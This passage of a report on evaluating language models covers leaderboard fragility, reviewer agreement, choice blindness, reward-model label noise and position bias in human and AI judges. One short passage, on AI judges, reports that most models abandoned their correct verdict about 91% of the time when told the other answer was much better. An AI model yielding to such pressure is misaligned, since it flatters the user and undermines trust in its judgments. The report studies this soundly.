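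The top ranking was much harder to change on MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared two-turn questions on which 58 skilled reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared six models. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude v1 as the leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, compared with 0.003% on Chatbot Arena. Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because most Arena votes involved neither of the top two models. The Arena set covered 64 models, so the average model took part in about 1,800 votes, against about 1,100 on MT-bench. The difference is still large when measured against those averages, since the two votes deleted from Arena equal about 0.1% of an average model's votes there, compared with about 8% for the 92 deleted from MT-bench.

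Huang and colleagues suggest that expert reviewers and carefully designed questions made MT-bench's ranking more robust. Another likely reason is that its top models were further apart. When the researchers removed every vote involving the Arena leader's closest rival, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. Close competition therefore explains why two deletions were enough, but perhaps not the whole difference from MT-bench.

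### What the fragility means

Two surprising losses lower the Elo score of a model with 1,800 votes by about one point. The top two models must therefore have been about a point apart, so one would beat the other about 50.1% of the time. Confirming a lead that small would take close to a million decisive votes between the two, so the data could not show which was better. A user would not have noticed the difference.

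The study is strong evidence that first place means little when the leaders are nearly tied, as they were in this data. It is much weaker evidence that the rest of the ranking was wrong. Losing votes at random also does much less harm than losing the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 1% of the Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the leader kept first place in every trial.

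Fragility also doesn't prove that reviewers voted badly, because close competition alone can make a ranking fragile. In the historical records of the NBA, the American basketball league, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, even though the results of basketball games don't depend on reviewers' opinions.

Accounting for uncertainty makes rankings harder to change, up to a point. When Huang and colleagues used ranks based on overlapping intervals, it took 29 deleted votes rather than 2 to change which Arena models ranked first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a slightly different procedure on the same Arena votes and needed 5 deletions or 3 reversed votes. When they also required the new order to hold with clearly separated intervals, they needed 13 times as many changes on average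 across their datasets. Changes chosen at random barely affected the ranking.

These Arena votes date from the site's early period. Today's text leaderboard has about 160 times as many votes, so deleting two would matter only if the leading models were even closer in score. Developers can still release models of nearly equal strength, and this is most likely at the top of a leaderboard.

### What a single ranking hides

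All these calculations assume that a single number can describe each model's strength. Suppose instead that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Collecting more votes would not correct these predictions.

A more common problem is that models are good at different things. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on prompts from several topics, using an AI judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. These figures are rough, with just 30 prompts per topic, but they show how much the overall result depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts were about games and half about films, GPT-4 would win 75% overall and lead by 191 points.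 If nine in ten were about films, it would win about 58% and lead by 53, though neither model had changed. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, calls the arena's leaderboard positions indicative because they depend on who visits and what they ask.

People also differ in what they want. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) weighted its reviewers to match US and UK census data and found that preferences differed significantly between demographic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the clear overall winner among 28 models, so a single ranking can be informative even when tastes vary. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

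*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) argues that most individual users' rankings are almost unrelated to the overall ranking. But a ranking built from one person's votes contains a lot of random error, so some mismatch would appear even if everyone had the same tastes.

Moondra and colleagues make the broadest case against a single ranking. They analyzed 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings for different languages and tasks. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. For over 96% of votes, at least one of a set of five rankings gave the actual winner a sufficiently high probability. The single overall ranking did so for 21%.

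The language differences deserve attention, but the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it, and with just two rankings, one the exact reverse of the other, the winner of every vote would be ahead in one of them. Some of the groups had as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. They also report that about two-thirds of decisive votes (72% elsewhere in the paper) cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. That much cancellation can happen even without groups that have conflicting tastes. If the better model in each pair won 64% of the votes, the 36% it lost would cancel an equal number of its wins, so 72% of the votes would cancel out.

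A single ranking also doesn't show how much each preference matters. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that if preferences depend on something the analyst can't see, and every pair is equally likely to come up, the fit ranks models by their average chance of winning, not by their average benefit to users. For example, 60 users in 100 might find model X slightly more pleasant than model Y, while the other 40 can't use X at all because it handles their language badly. X would win 60% of the votes and lead by 70 points, even though replacing Y with X would do far more harm than good.

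One remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each language or task. Each ranking needs enough votes of its own, so detecting a 55% win rate in each of ten languages takes about 7,800 decisive votes per pair of models, instead of 780 for a single ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one list but choosing its top places so that no sizable minority of users prefers the same excluded model to every model in those places. For a top ten, a sizable minority would be on the order of a tenth of users. The method needs at least on the order of ten comparisons from each user, but Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 votes averaged fewer than three per user.

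## How often reviewers agree with each other and with themselves

The more often reviewers disagree about the same pair, the more votes a ranking needs. The agreement rates below range from about 56% to 82%, but researchers calculated them in different ways, so a higher figure doesn't always mean reviewers agreed more.

### Agreement in six sets of judgments

Agreement was low in some of the early data for training chatbots. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites a finding that Anthropic's researchers agreed with annotators about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of some 169,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Guessing would give about 50%. When Wu had 50 crowd workers judge pairs from the same collection, they agreed with the original choices only 56.1% of the time.

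Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from the work of 44 occupations, recruiting experts with an average of 14 years of experience. For each of the 220 public tasks, they took three outputs from each model and had three professional graders from the same occupation compare each output with a human expert's work. Grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. Two graders of the same output agreed 70.8% of the time.

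*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for scientists, in which a researcher asks a question about the scientific literature and two models answer it from the same retrieved papers. The first 102 participants had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues gave 400 of the participants' comparisons to a second expert from a closely related field, who agreed 82% of the time. When the original reviewers judged comparisons again after at least two weeks, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time.

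In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared research proposals by 24 AI systems. Every system received the titles and abstracts of the same earlier papers and had to propose a new method. Experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared AI-written legal work. A lawyer's preference matched that of most other lawyers 66.2% of the time.

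| Data | Who judged | What they compared | Agreement | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, cited by Wu | Anthropic researchers and annotators | Chatbot answers | 63% | Wu does not say |
| Wu's experiment | Crowd workers, against the HH-RLHF labels | Short chatbot answers | 56.1% | No tie option |
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Professionals from the same occupation | AI and human work products | 70.8% | Half credit for a tie against a win |
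| SciArena (Zhao and colleagues) | Published researchers | Answers citing scientific papers | 82% between experts, 94% with themselves | Allowed, scoring not explained |
| Ideation Arena (Chen and colleagues) | Computer scientists | Research proposals | 56.8% | Half a vote for each side |
| JudgmentBench (Yang and colleagues) | Practicing lawyers | Legal work at three quality levels | 66.2% with the majority of other lawyers | No tie option |

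### What 71% agreement means

In GDPval, a grader's verdict H is 1 if they prefer the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 if they call a tie. For two graders of the same output,

agreement = mean of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts score 1, a tie against a win scores 0.5, and opposite winners score 0. A result of 71% therefore means that graders gave the same verdict between 42% and 71% of the time. The share is 42% if every disagreement was between a tie and a win, and 71% if every disagreement was between opposite winners.

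Some of this 71% agreement is due to chance. Suppose nobody calls a tie and each grader prefers the AI's work 40% of the time, close to GPT-5's 39.0% win rate. Two graders would then agree by chance 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.71 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.40.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because they say it is less suited to ordered scores like 0, 0.5 and 1. But weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was designed for ordered scores, and SciArena reports it. Without a correction for chance, it's hard to compare agreement across models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more on weaker models, and explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a human expert's. Chance also raises agreement when a model rarely wins.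 GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who picked its work that often at random would agree 78% of the time.

Agreement can also give a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose one output really is better and each grader picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a probability p of about 0.82 that a single grader is right. A majority of three graders would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%.

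The 92% is probably too optimistic, because graders' errors are unlikely to be independent, partly because some comparisons are harder than others. If every grader got the clearest 42% of comparisons right and effectively tossed a coin on the other 58%, two graders would agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). Each grader would also be right 71% of the time. A majority of three would be no more accurate, because it would still be right on only half of the close comparisons.

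Graders from one occupation may also share mistaken beliefs. Suppose 82% of them pick the better output on four-fifths of comparisons, but a common misconception leads 82% of them to pick the worse one on the rest. Agreement is again 71%, while a single grader is right 69% of the time and a majority of three is right 75% of the time. Even a majority of a thousand graders would be right no more than 80% of the time. All of these cases produce the same agreement rate, so distinguishing them would require reference answers.

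A follow-up in GDPval shows how much verdicts depend on the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and asked other experts to rate how bad the failures were. In 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the variation comes from the measure. Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer with the majority of the others, and a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. If lawyers split 66 to 34 on every comparison, each would match the majority about 66% of the time, but two lawyers picked at random would agree only about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). The lawyers also usually saw different versions of the documents, so their 66.2% measures agreement that, for example, "excellent" versions of a memo beat "good" ones. Some would have agreed more or less often if they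 had seen identical texts.

SciArena's 82% agreement is reasonably consistent with its weighted kappa of 0.76. About 11% of all SciArena votes were "tie" or "both bad", and with that mix two reviewers would give identical verdicts about 40% of the time by chance. Ordinary kappa would then be 0.70, and partial credit for near matches could raise it to 0.76. If Zhao and colleagues had left out ties, kappa would be about 0.64, so they probably kept them in.

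Ideation Arena's figures do not fit together. Besides the 56.8%, Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two reviewers. About 10.6% of the overall verdicts were ties, a category that includes "both bad". Under GDPval's formula, chance agreement would be 50.6%, and the corrected score would be

(0.568 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.13

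If the 56.8% instead counts only identical verdicts, chance agreement is about 41% and the corrected score is 0.27. Even with the most generous partial credit for ties, alpha would stay below 0.4. The reported 0.61 would be possible only if the pairs that several experts judged drew far more ties than the rest. Average agreement was 54% and 56% in small pilots with biologists and physicists, which makes the reported alpha more doubtful than the 56.8%. Comparing that alpha with SciArena's 0.76 would suggest that the two groups of experts were almost equally consistent, which the raw agreement doesn't support.

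The tasks also differ. A SciArena reviewer can judge whether an answer addresses the question and explains the cited papers clearly, while a reviewer of a research proposal has to predict how an experiment that nobody has run would turn out. Ideation Arena also asked its experts which idea they would rather invest their own time and resources in. Two good scientists can reasonably answer that differently, so some of the experts' disagreement is not error.

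SciArena's design probably raised agreement as well, because Zhao and colleagues matched the second expert's background to the first's and had the models write in plain text to reduce the effect of formatting. GDPval's graders spent almost two hours on a new task and still disagreed often, so spending longer on each comparison doesn't guarantee high agreement.

A ranking can be stable even when agreement between individuals is low. Chen and colleagues recalculated the Ideation Arena leaderboard 200 times, using a random half of the experts each time. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. Any preference that most of the experts shared would have shown up in every half.

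### Carelessness and differences in taste

Evaluators can learn a lot about why reviewers disagree by having them judge the same pair twice. Careless reviewers will often contradict themselves the second time. Reviewers who want different things will disagree with each other, but each will repeat their own verdict.

SciArena, by Zhao and colleagues, found that experts who judged the same pair twice gave the same verdict 94% of the time, while two different experts agreed 82% of the time. Reviewers with fixed opinions would match their own verdicts 94% of the time if they slipped about 3% of the time. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, two different experts would also agree 94% of the time, so about two-thirds of their 18% disagreement came from lasting differences between them.

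The pattern was clearest in the humanities and social sciences, where experts agreed with each other least (78%) and with themselves most (96%). In healthcare, they agreed with each other 87% of the time and with themselves 91%. With only 100 questions per field, some of this contrast may be due to chance. The 94% may also be slightly high, because two weeks is short enough for some reviewers to remember what they chose.

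Reviewers can keep disagreeing because they differ in knowledge as well as taste. One expert may know that a cited paper doesn't support the claim, while the other has never read it. Both will give the same verdicts two weeks later, even though only one of them is right. Self-consistency is therefore better evidence that the reviewers weren't careless than that their disagreement is a legitimate difference in taste.

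Real differences in taste seem to be common. Wu cites *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that reviewers' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples, more because of systematic factors than random noise. For example, one reviewer may want a two-sentence explanation of inflation, while another wants a page with examples. A third reviewer can break the tie, but that only shows which taste is more common among the three.

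This matters for training because, as Wu points out, developers often collect only one judgment per pair. If the reviewer happens to like short answers, the reward model learns that the short answer was better, and the data don't show that another reviewer would have chosen the longer one. Collecting several judgments per pair would let a developer see when reviewers disagreed, and asking the same reviewers again would show whether they were undecided or consistently disagreed.

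### An experiment on choice blindness

Reviewers might also be unreliable because they barely know what they chose. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, which Wu cites, participants chose between faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu tried this with chatbot answers. The 50 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short answers. After some choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, it was the answer the participant had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or indicate which had been A and which B.

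Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four. One participant, comparing answers on why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu calculates a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% by treating the 200 trials as independent. But the 18 reports came from only 11 people, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, most people clearly failed to object to most swaps.

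### What an unnoticed swap implies

Wu concludes that the preferences used to train AI depend on how researchers ask for them and are less stable than developers assume. The swap experiment is weak evidence for this, because a reviewer could choose an output for good reasons and still fail to notice the swap on a later page.

Wu's own analysis of the written reasons suggests that many participants did remember their choice. AI raters, whose work Wu says was checked manually, sorted the 200 responses as follows:

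| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

More people defended the answer they had originally chosen than the one on the screen. Including those that pointed out the swap, 87 of the 200 responses showed some trace of the original choice, compared with 42 that fit the swapped answer. Some participants may have written from memory without rereading the text. Others may have noticed something odd and carried on, since paid workers have little reason to dispute what a website shows them. Nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had not reported any swap when it happened.

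Wu replies that it makes no difference whether reviewers noticed a swap without reporting it, because the platform records the same wrong label either way. But in ordinary data collection, the platform records the choice when the reviewer clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. The 91% is the share of swaps that reviewers didn't report, so it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

A researcher could test whether the first choices were arbitrary by showing the same pairs again later, with the answers in a new order and no hint about the earlier choice. Wu lists this as future work. SciArena's 94% shows that trained experts can do well on such a test, but they care about the questions and know the subject. Crowd workers reading answers to strangers' questions may do much worse. Crowd workers' 56.1% agreement with the original HH-RLHF labels is better evidence of a problem than the swaps,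 though the original labels may also be unreliable.

The experiment does cast doubt on reviewers' explanations, because about a fifth of the responses defended a choice that the participant had never made. Some evaluators, such as GDPval's researchers, read reviewers' written reasons to find out why a model lost, but people can produce plausible reasons on demand. Professionals who have spent an hour or more on a comparison are less likely to forget which output they preferred, but nobody has run the swap test on them.

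### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm training. Wu reversed the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

The models' accuracy fell little even when many labels were wrong. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Its accuracy fell to chance level only at 50%, where the labels were pure noise. The average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

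Careless votes also narrow the gap between models on a leaderboard, but the better model usually stays ahead. A smaller gap does make the order of the scores easier to reverse. DeBERTa gave the higher score to a different answer on 11% of test pairs when 10% of the labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were reversed.

Errors on close calls did more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers had the most similar scores, DeBERTa's choice changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest score differences. Wu argues that close calls are also where people's choices are least stable. But a reviewer who can't decide will pick each answer about half the time, so reversing every label in the group resembles a mistake shared by all reviewers more than it resembles indecision.

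In a final test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked answers that were no better than random ones, yet the scores it gave its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from. This happens with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who looked only at those scores would think training was working.

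These experiments show the effect of a given share of wrong labels, but not how large that share is in real datasets. Wu suggests that HH-RLHF's 63% agreement implies 10–15% noise. If both sides err independently and equally often, that agreement implies an error rate of about 25% each. Some of the disagreement may also be a matter of taste, so it's unclear how many labels are wrong.

AI judges have different problems from human judges. Wu calmly told 15 AI models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine corrected the claim almost every time. But when Wu stated the model's choice correctly and said the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

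### Do experts judge better with a preference or a rubric?

If preferences are this variable, evaluators might do better with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. To get outputs of known quality, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", which differed in depth, precision, completeness and other respects. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level with a rubric or compared the three in pairs. The lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience.

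| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, per task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The 0.908 correlation and the 66.9% come from the same judgments. The correlation looks much more impressive because it pools all the lawyers who worked on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each lawyer independently favors the higher level 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. For a client who relies on one lawyer, the 66.9% is the relevant figure.

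The rubrics did badly partly because documents of different quality got the same points on about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. The experts who wrote the rubrics for these tasks may not have had in mind the six qualities that Yang and colleagues varied. A rubric that covered depth and precision more closely might have done much better, so the result is evidence against these rubrics more than against rubrics in general.

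The intended quality is also an imperfect standard, because a model asked for excellent work doesn't always produce it. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, chose the "excellent" document over the "good" one only 69 times out of 100. Some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments that the "excellent" draft was worse.

Length is the bigger complication, since the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 further pairs and had returning lawyers judge them. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance. If that share applies to the whole 16.9-point advantage, about 6 points remain, and the lawyers would have favored the higher level about 56% of the time without the effect of length. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, though length may have contributed to that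 result too.

Yang and colleagues note that good legal work is often longer because it covers more exceptions and details, so not all of the length effect is bias. They also acknowledge that the comparisons may have been fast partly because reviewers took shortcuts, such as choosing the longer document. Preferences from a group of lawyers look like the better choice for ranking similar legal documents quickly. A firm that wants to know what is wrong with a draft still needs a rubric or written comments, because a preference doesn't include the reason one document won.

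## Whether the position of an answer changes the verdict

A position effect is a change in verdict caused by where or when an output appears rather than its content. Two reviewers who see the same pair of answers in different orders may disagree partly for this reason. If one model always gets the favored position, the votes share the same error, and collecting more of them will not remove it.

### Screen side, reading order and the previous pair

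In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

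People may have preferred the right-hand side, or they may have looked from left to right and favored what they saw last. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers are used to looking around before they choose, which would favor the last item. Psychologists call an advantage for the last item a recency effect and an advantage for the first a primacy effect.

On an arena, too, reviewers usually read the left-hand answer first, because English speakers tend to start on the left. They may read the right-hand answer first if they read Arabic or Hebrew, or if that answer finishes loading first. An experimenter could separate the effects of screen side and reading order by showing the answers one at a time and varying which side appears first. The human figures below include only which slot won, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

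The previous pair may also affect a verdict. A mediocre answer can look good after two terrible ones. But this contrast should help both new answers about equally, so it is more likely to change whether a reviewer presses "both are bad" than which answer they prefer. Researchers can test for it by checking whether verdicts depend on how good the previous pair was. A reviewer's recent choices are more likely to change the winner. Someone who has just pressed the left button three times may press it again out of habit, or feel that the right is due a turn.

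### What the human data show

The most-cited figure for human reviewers of AI text comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for training reward models. For most tasks, at least three reviewers compared two answers to the same prompt. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest were ties. With roughly 9,100 tasks, this 5.1-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap (3.7 points) came from pairs in which the winner was only "slightly better", where a small bias could most easily change the result.

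However, reviewers may have leaned toward Response 2 because it was better more often. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written it more often. Reviewers also scored each answer's helpfulness separately, and Response 2 got the higher score in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1, which is consistent with a difference in quality. The true position effect could therefore be much smaller than 5.1 points. But reviewers could see both answers while scoring, so a recency effect could have raised Response 2's helpfulness scores too.

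SciArena gives a better estimate because it draws both models at random, so the models in the two positions should be about equally strong. Zhao and colleagues report 9,107 votes for answer A and 9,392 for answer B, so B won 50.8% of the decisive votes. The usual margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the result is just outside what chance would normally produce. However, many votes came from the same researchers, which makes the real margin wider. Any average lean towards B was probably small, at least among trained experts reading plain text.

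The dataset from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite lean, toward answer A. Paid annotators compared answers in seven languages on five criteria. When they named a winner, they chose A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. This is a far larger effect than in the other two datasets if the order was random, but if it wasn't, A may have come from a stronger model more often. Only one annotator judged each comparison before a colleague or the team lead reviewed it, so the data can't show whether different people shared the lean toward A.

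Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report that people preferred the second answer (B) almost exactly half the time. This figure can't show whether position affected people's choices, because the researchers used existing votes and randomly relabeled the two answers as A and B. Even if every voter had picked the answer on the left, about half the winners would have been labeled B.

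### How automated judges compare

Position effects are easier to measure in AI judges than in people, because a researcher can show a judge the same pair in both orders without it remembering the earlier comparison. When Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve judges, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same on average. The answer shown first won both times in 15.0% of cases, and the answer shown second in 4.2%. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 30% of AI judges' verdicts on specific qualities of translations changed after a swap. The direction of the effect varies between judges and tests. Wedgwood and colleagues instead found a preference for the second answer, which GPT-5.1 chose 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Stronger judges usually change fewer verdicts. In the twelve-judge test, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept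 about 87% of theirs, compared with 31% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. All these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the figures may overstate the problem for the newest ones.

Position can also make a judge look more or less accurate. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge agreed with human verdicts 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second, with the answers and verdicts unchanged.

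### Why an even split proves little

Suppose 100 reviewers compare two equally good answers and can't decide between them. When undecided, fifty of them always pick the answer on the left, and the other fifty always pick the one on the right. Each answer gets 50 votes, but if the answers swapped places, all 100 reviewers would change their verdict.

Qwen3-32B, one of the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, chose each position almost equally often, but only 68.1% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers swapped positions. SciArena's near-even totals could hide a similar problem, although nothing in its data suggests one on that scale.

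To find out, an evaluator needs verdicts on the same pairs in both orders. Let f be the share of pairs in which the answer in the first slot wins both times, and s the share in which the answer in the second slot does. If there are no ties,

lean towards the first slot = f − s

verdicts that change with the order = f + s

If the answer shown first wins in both orders for 15% of pairs, and the answer shown second wins in both orders for another 15%, there is no overall lean toward either position, but the winner differs between the two orders in 30% of pairs.

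In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers judge 15 pairs of answers, and the same 15 pairs with the order reversed. They report an order bias of 0.20 for the workers and 0.32 for Vicuna, an early open language model.

The 0.20 is the larger of f and s, and the smaller could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. The lean toward one slot could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, and between 20% and 40% of verdicts changed with the order. Someone who chose at random would pick the first slot both times in about 25% of pairs and the second slot both times in another 25%, so the workers did better than chance. Some of their changed verdicts may still have come from carelessness rather than position.

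A fairer test would also repeat some pairs without swapping the answers. If reviewers contradicted themselves on 10% of those pairs and 16% of the swapped ones, the order of the answers would account for roughly 6 of the 16 percentage points.

### Why people are harder to test than AI judges

Someone who recognizes a pair when it reappears in the other order may repeat their earlier verdict to seem consistent, which would hide a position effect. Koo and colleagues' workers saw each pair in both orders within a set of 30 comparisons, so they had a good chance of recognizing some. Wu's choice-blindness experiment also suggests that some people remember what they chose even when the screen shows something else.

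Waiting longer between the two comparisons should help. SciArena's experts gave the same verdict 94% of the time after at least two weeks. This would be strong evidence that order rarely mattered if the answers were reversed the second time, but the paper's description of the test doesn't mention reversing them. If the order stayed the same, an expert who always favored the left-hand answer would have given the same verdict both times.

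Evaluators can avoid the memory problem by showing each order to different people. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, see answer X on the left, and the other half see it on the right. If X wins 48% of the time on the left and 53% on the right, moving it to the right raises its win rate by 5 percentage points. Its average win rate across both positions is 50.5%.

Detecting a lean of 5.1 points takes about 3,000 decisive votes, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Using different people for each order also measures only the average lean, so if 50 reviewers favored the left and 50 favored the right, their leans would cancel out and go undetected.

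### What random order corrects

Evaluators can keep a position effect from favoring one model, even if they don't know how large the effect is, by choosing the order of the answers at random for each comparison.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, reviewers can't call a tie, and the second answer has a 5.1-point advantage, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. The second answer then wins 52.55% of the time and the first wins 47.45%. If one model always comes second, its apparent lead is

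400 × log10(52.55 / 47.45) ≈ 18 Elo points

The lead shrinks as the order becomes more balanced:

| How often the model comes second | Its win rate | Its apparent lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 52.55% | 18 |
| 75% of the time | 51.28% | 9 |
| 60% of the time | 50.51% | 4 |
| 50% of the time | 50.00% | 0 |

An 18-point error from answer position would matter on a leaderboard where only 50 points separate the first model from the fiftieth. Randomizing the order of the answers reduces this error to zero on average. Over 1,000 votes, a model might still be shown second 53% of the time by chance, but that would add only about one point to its score, compared with an ordinary margin of error of about 21 points.

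Randomizing the order of answers turns position bias from a systematic error into a random one. Verdicts that depend only on position still have the same effect as careless votes and shrink the measured gaps between models.

A similar method works for training data. Wang and colleagues trained one type of reward model to read both answers together. They added a copy of each comparison to its training data, with the answers swapped and the label changed to match. A model that chose by position alone would be wrong on one of the two versions.

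### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

If the order wasn't balanced, analysts can sometimes correct for it afterwards. They add a position term, δ, to the Bradley-Terry model. When model i is in the first slot and model j is in the second,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + δ)))

As before, b_i and b_j are the models' strengths. δ is positive if the first slot has an advantage and negative if the second does. The computer estimates δ and the strengths together from the votes. Sports analysts use the same kind of term to allow for home advantage.

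SciArena already records which model came first in each comparison, so its ranking equation would only need an added constant, δ, to account for position. If the models in the two slots were equally strong overall, SciArena's totals would give a δ of about ln(9,107 / 9,392) = −0.03, or a 5-point Elo advantage for the second slot. Under the same assumptions as in the table, HelpSteer2-Preference's 5.1-point lean would give a δ of about −0.10, or 18 Elo points.

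The correction works only if the order varied. If model X came second in every comparison, an 18-point lead could mean that X was better or that the second slot had an advantage, and no calculation could separate the two explanations. The formula also assumes that the slot gives every model the same advantage on the strength scale. The advantage changes win rates most in close contests. A δ of −0.10 lowers the first model's chance of winning from 50% to about 47.5%, but from 90% only to about 89%.

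If some reviewers favor the left and others the right, a single δ can be close to zero even when many verdicts depend on the order. Analysts could fit a separate δ for each reviewer, but only for reviewers who have cast many votes. Professional graders rarely judge enough pairs for this, so it is better to balance the order from the start. Three graders per pair can't be divided evenly between the two orders, but adding a fourth would let each order appear twice.

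## How fatigue, haste and changing standards affect verdicts

A reviewer's verdict can depend on when they see a pair of answers, as well as on where each answer appears. They may judge less carefully at the end of a long session than at the start, and may expect more from a chatbot now than they did in 2023.

### What a tired reviewer might do differently

Suppose a reviewer sees the two nosebleed answers as their fortieth pair of the afternoon. Earlier in the day, they would have read both to the end and noticed that the answers give opposite advice about tilting the head. Now they read only the first few words of each, so their vote may be little better than chance.

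A tired reviewer may also judge by what is visible at a glance, such as a bold title or a longer answer. This distorts the results more than random votes would, because other tired reviewers will probably use the same shortcut.

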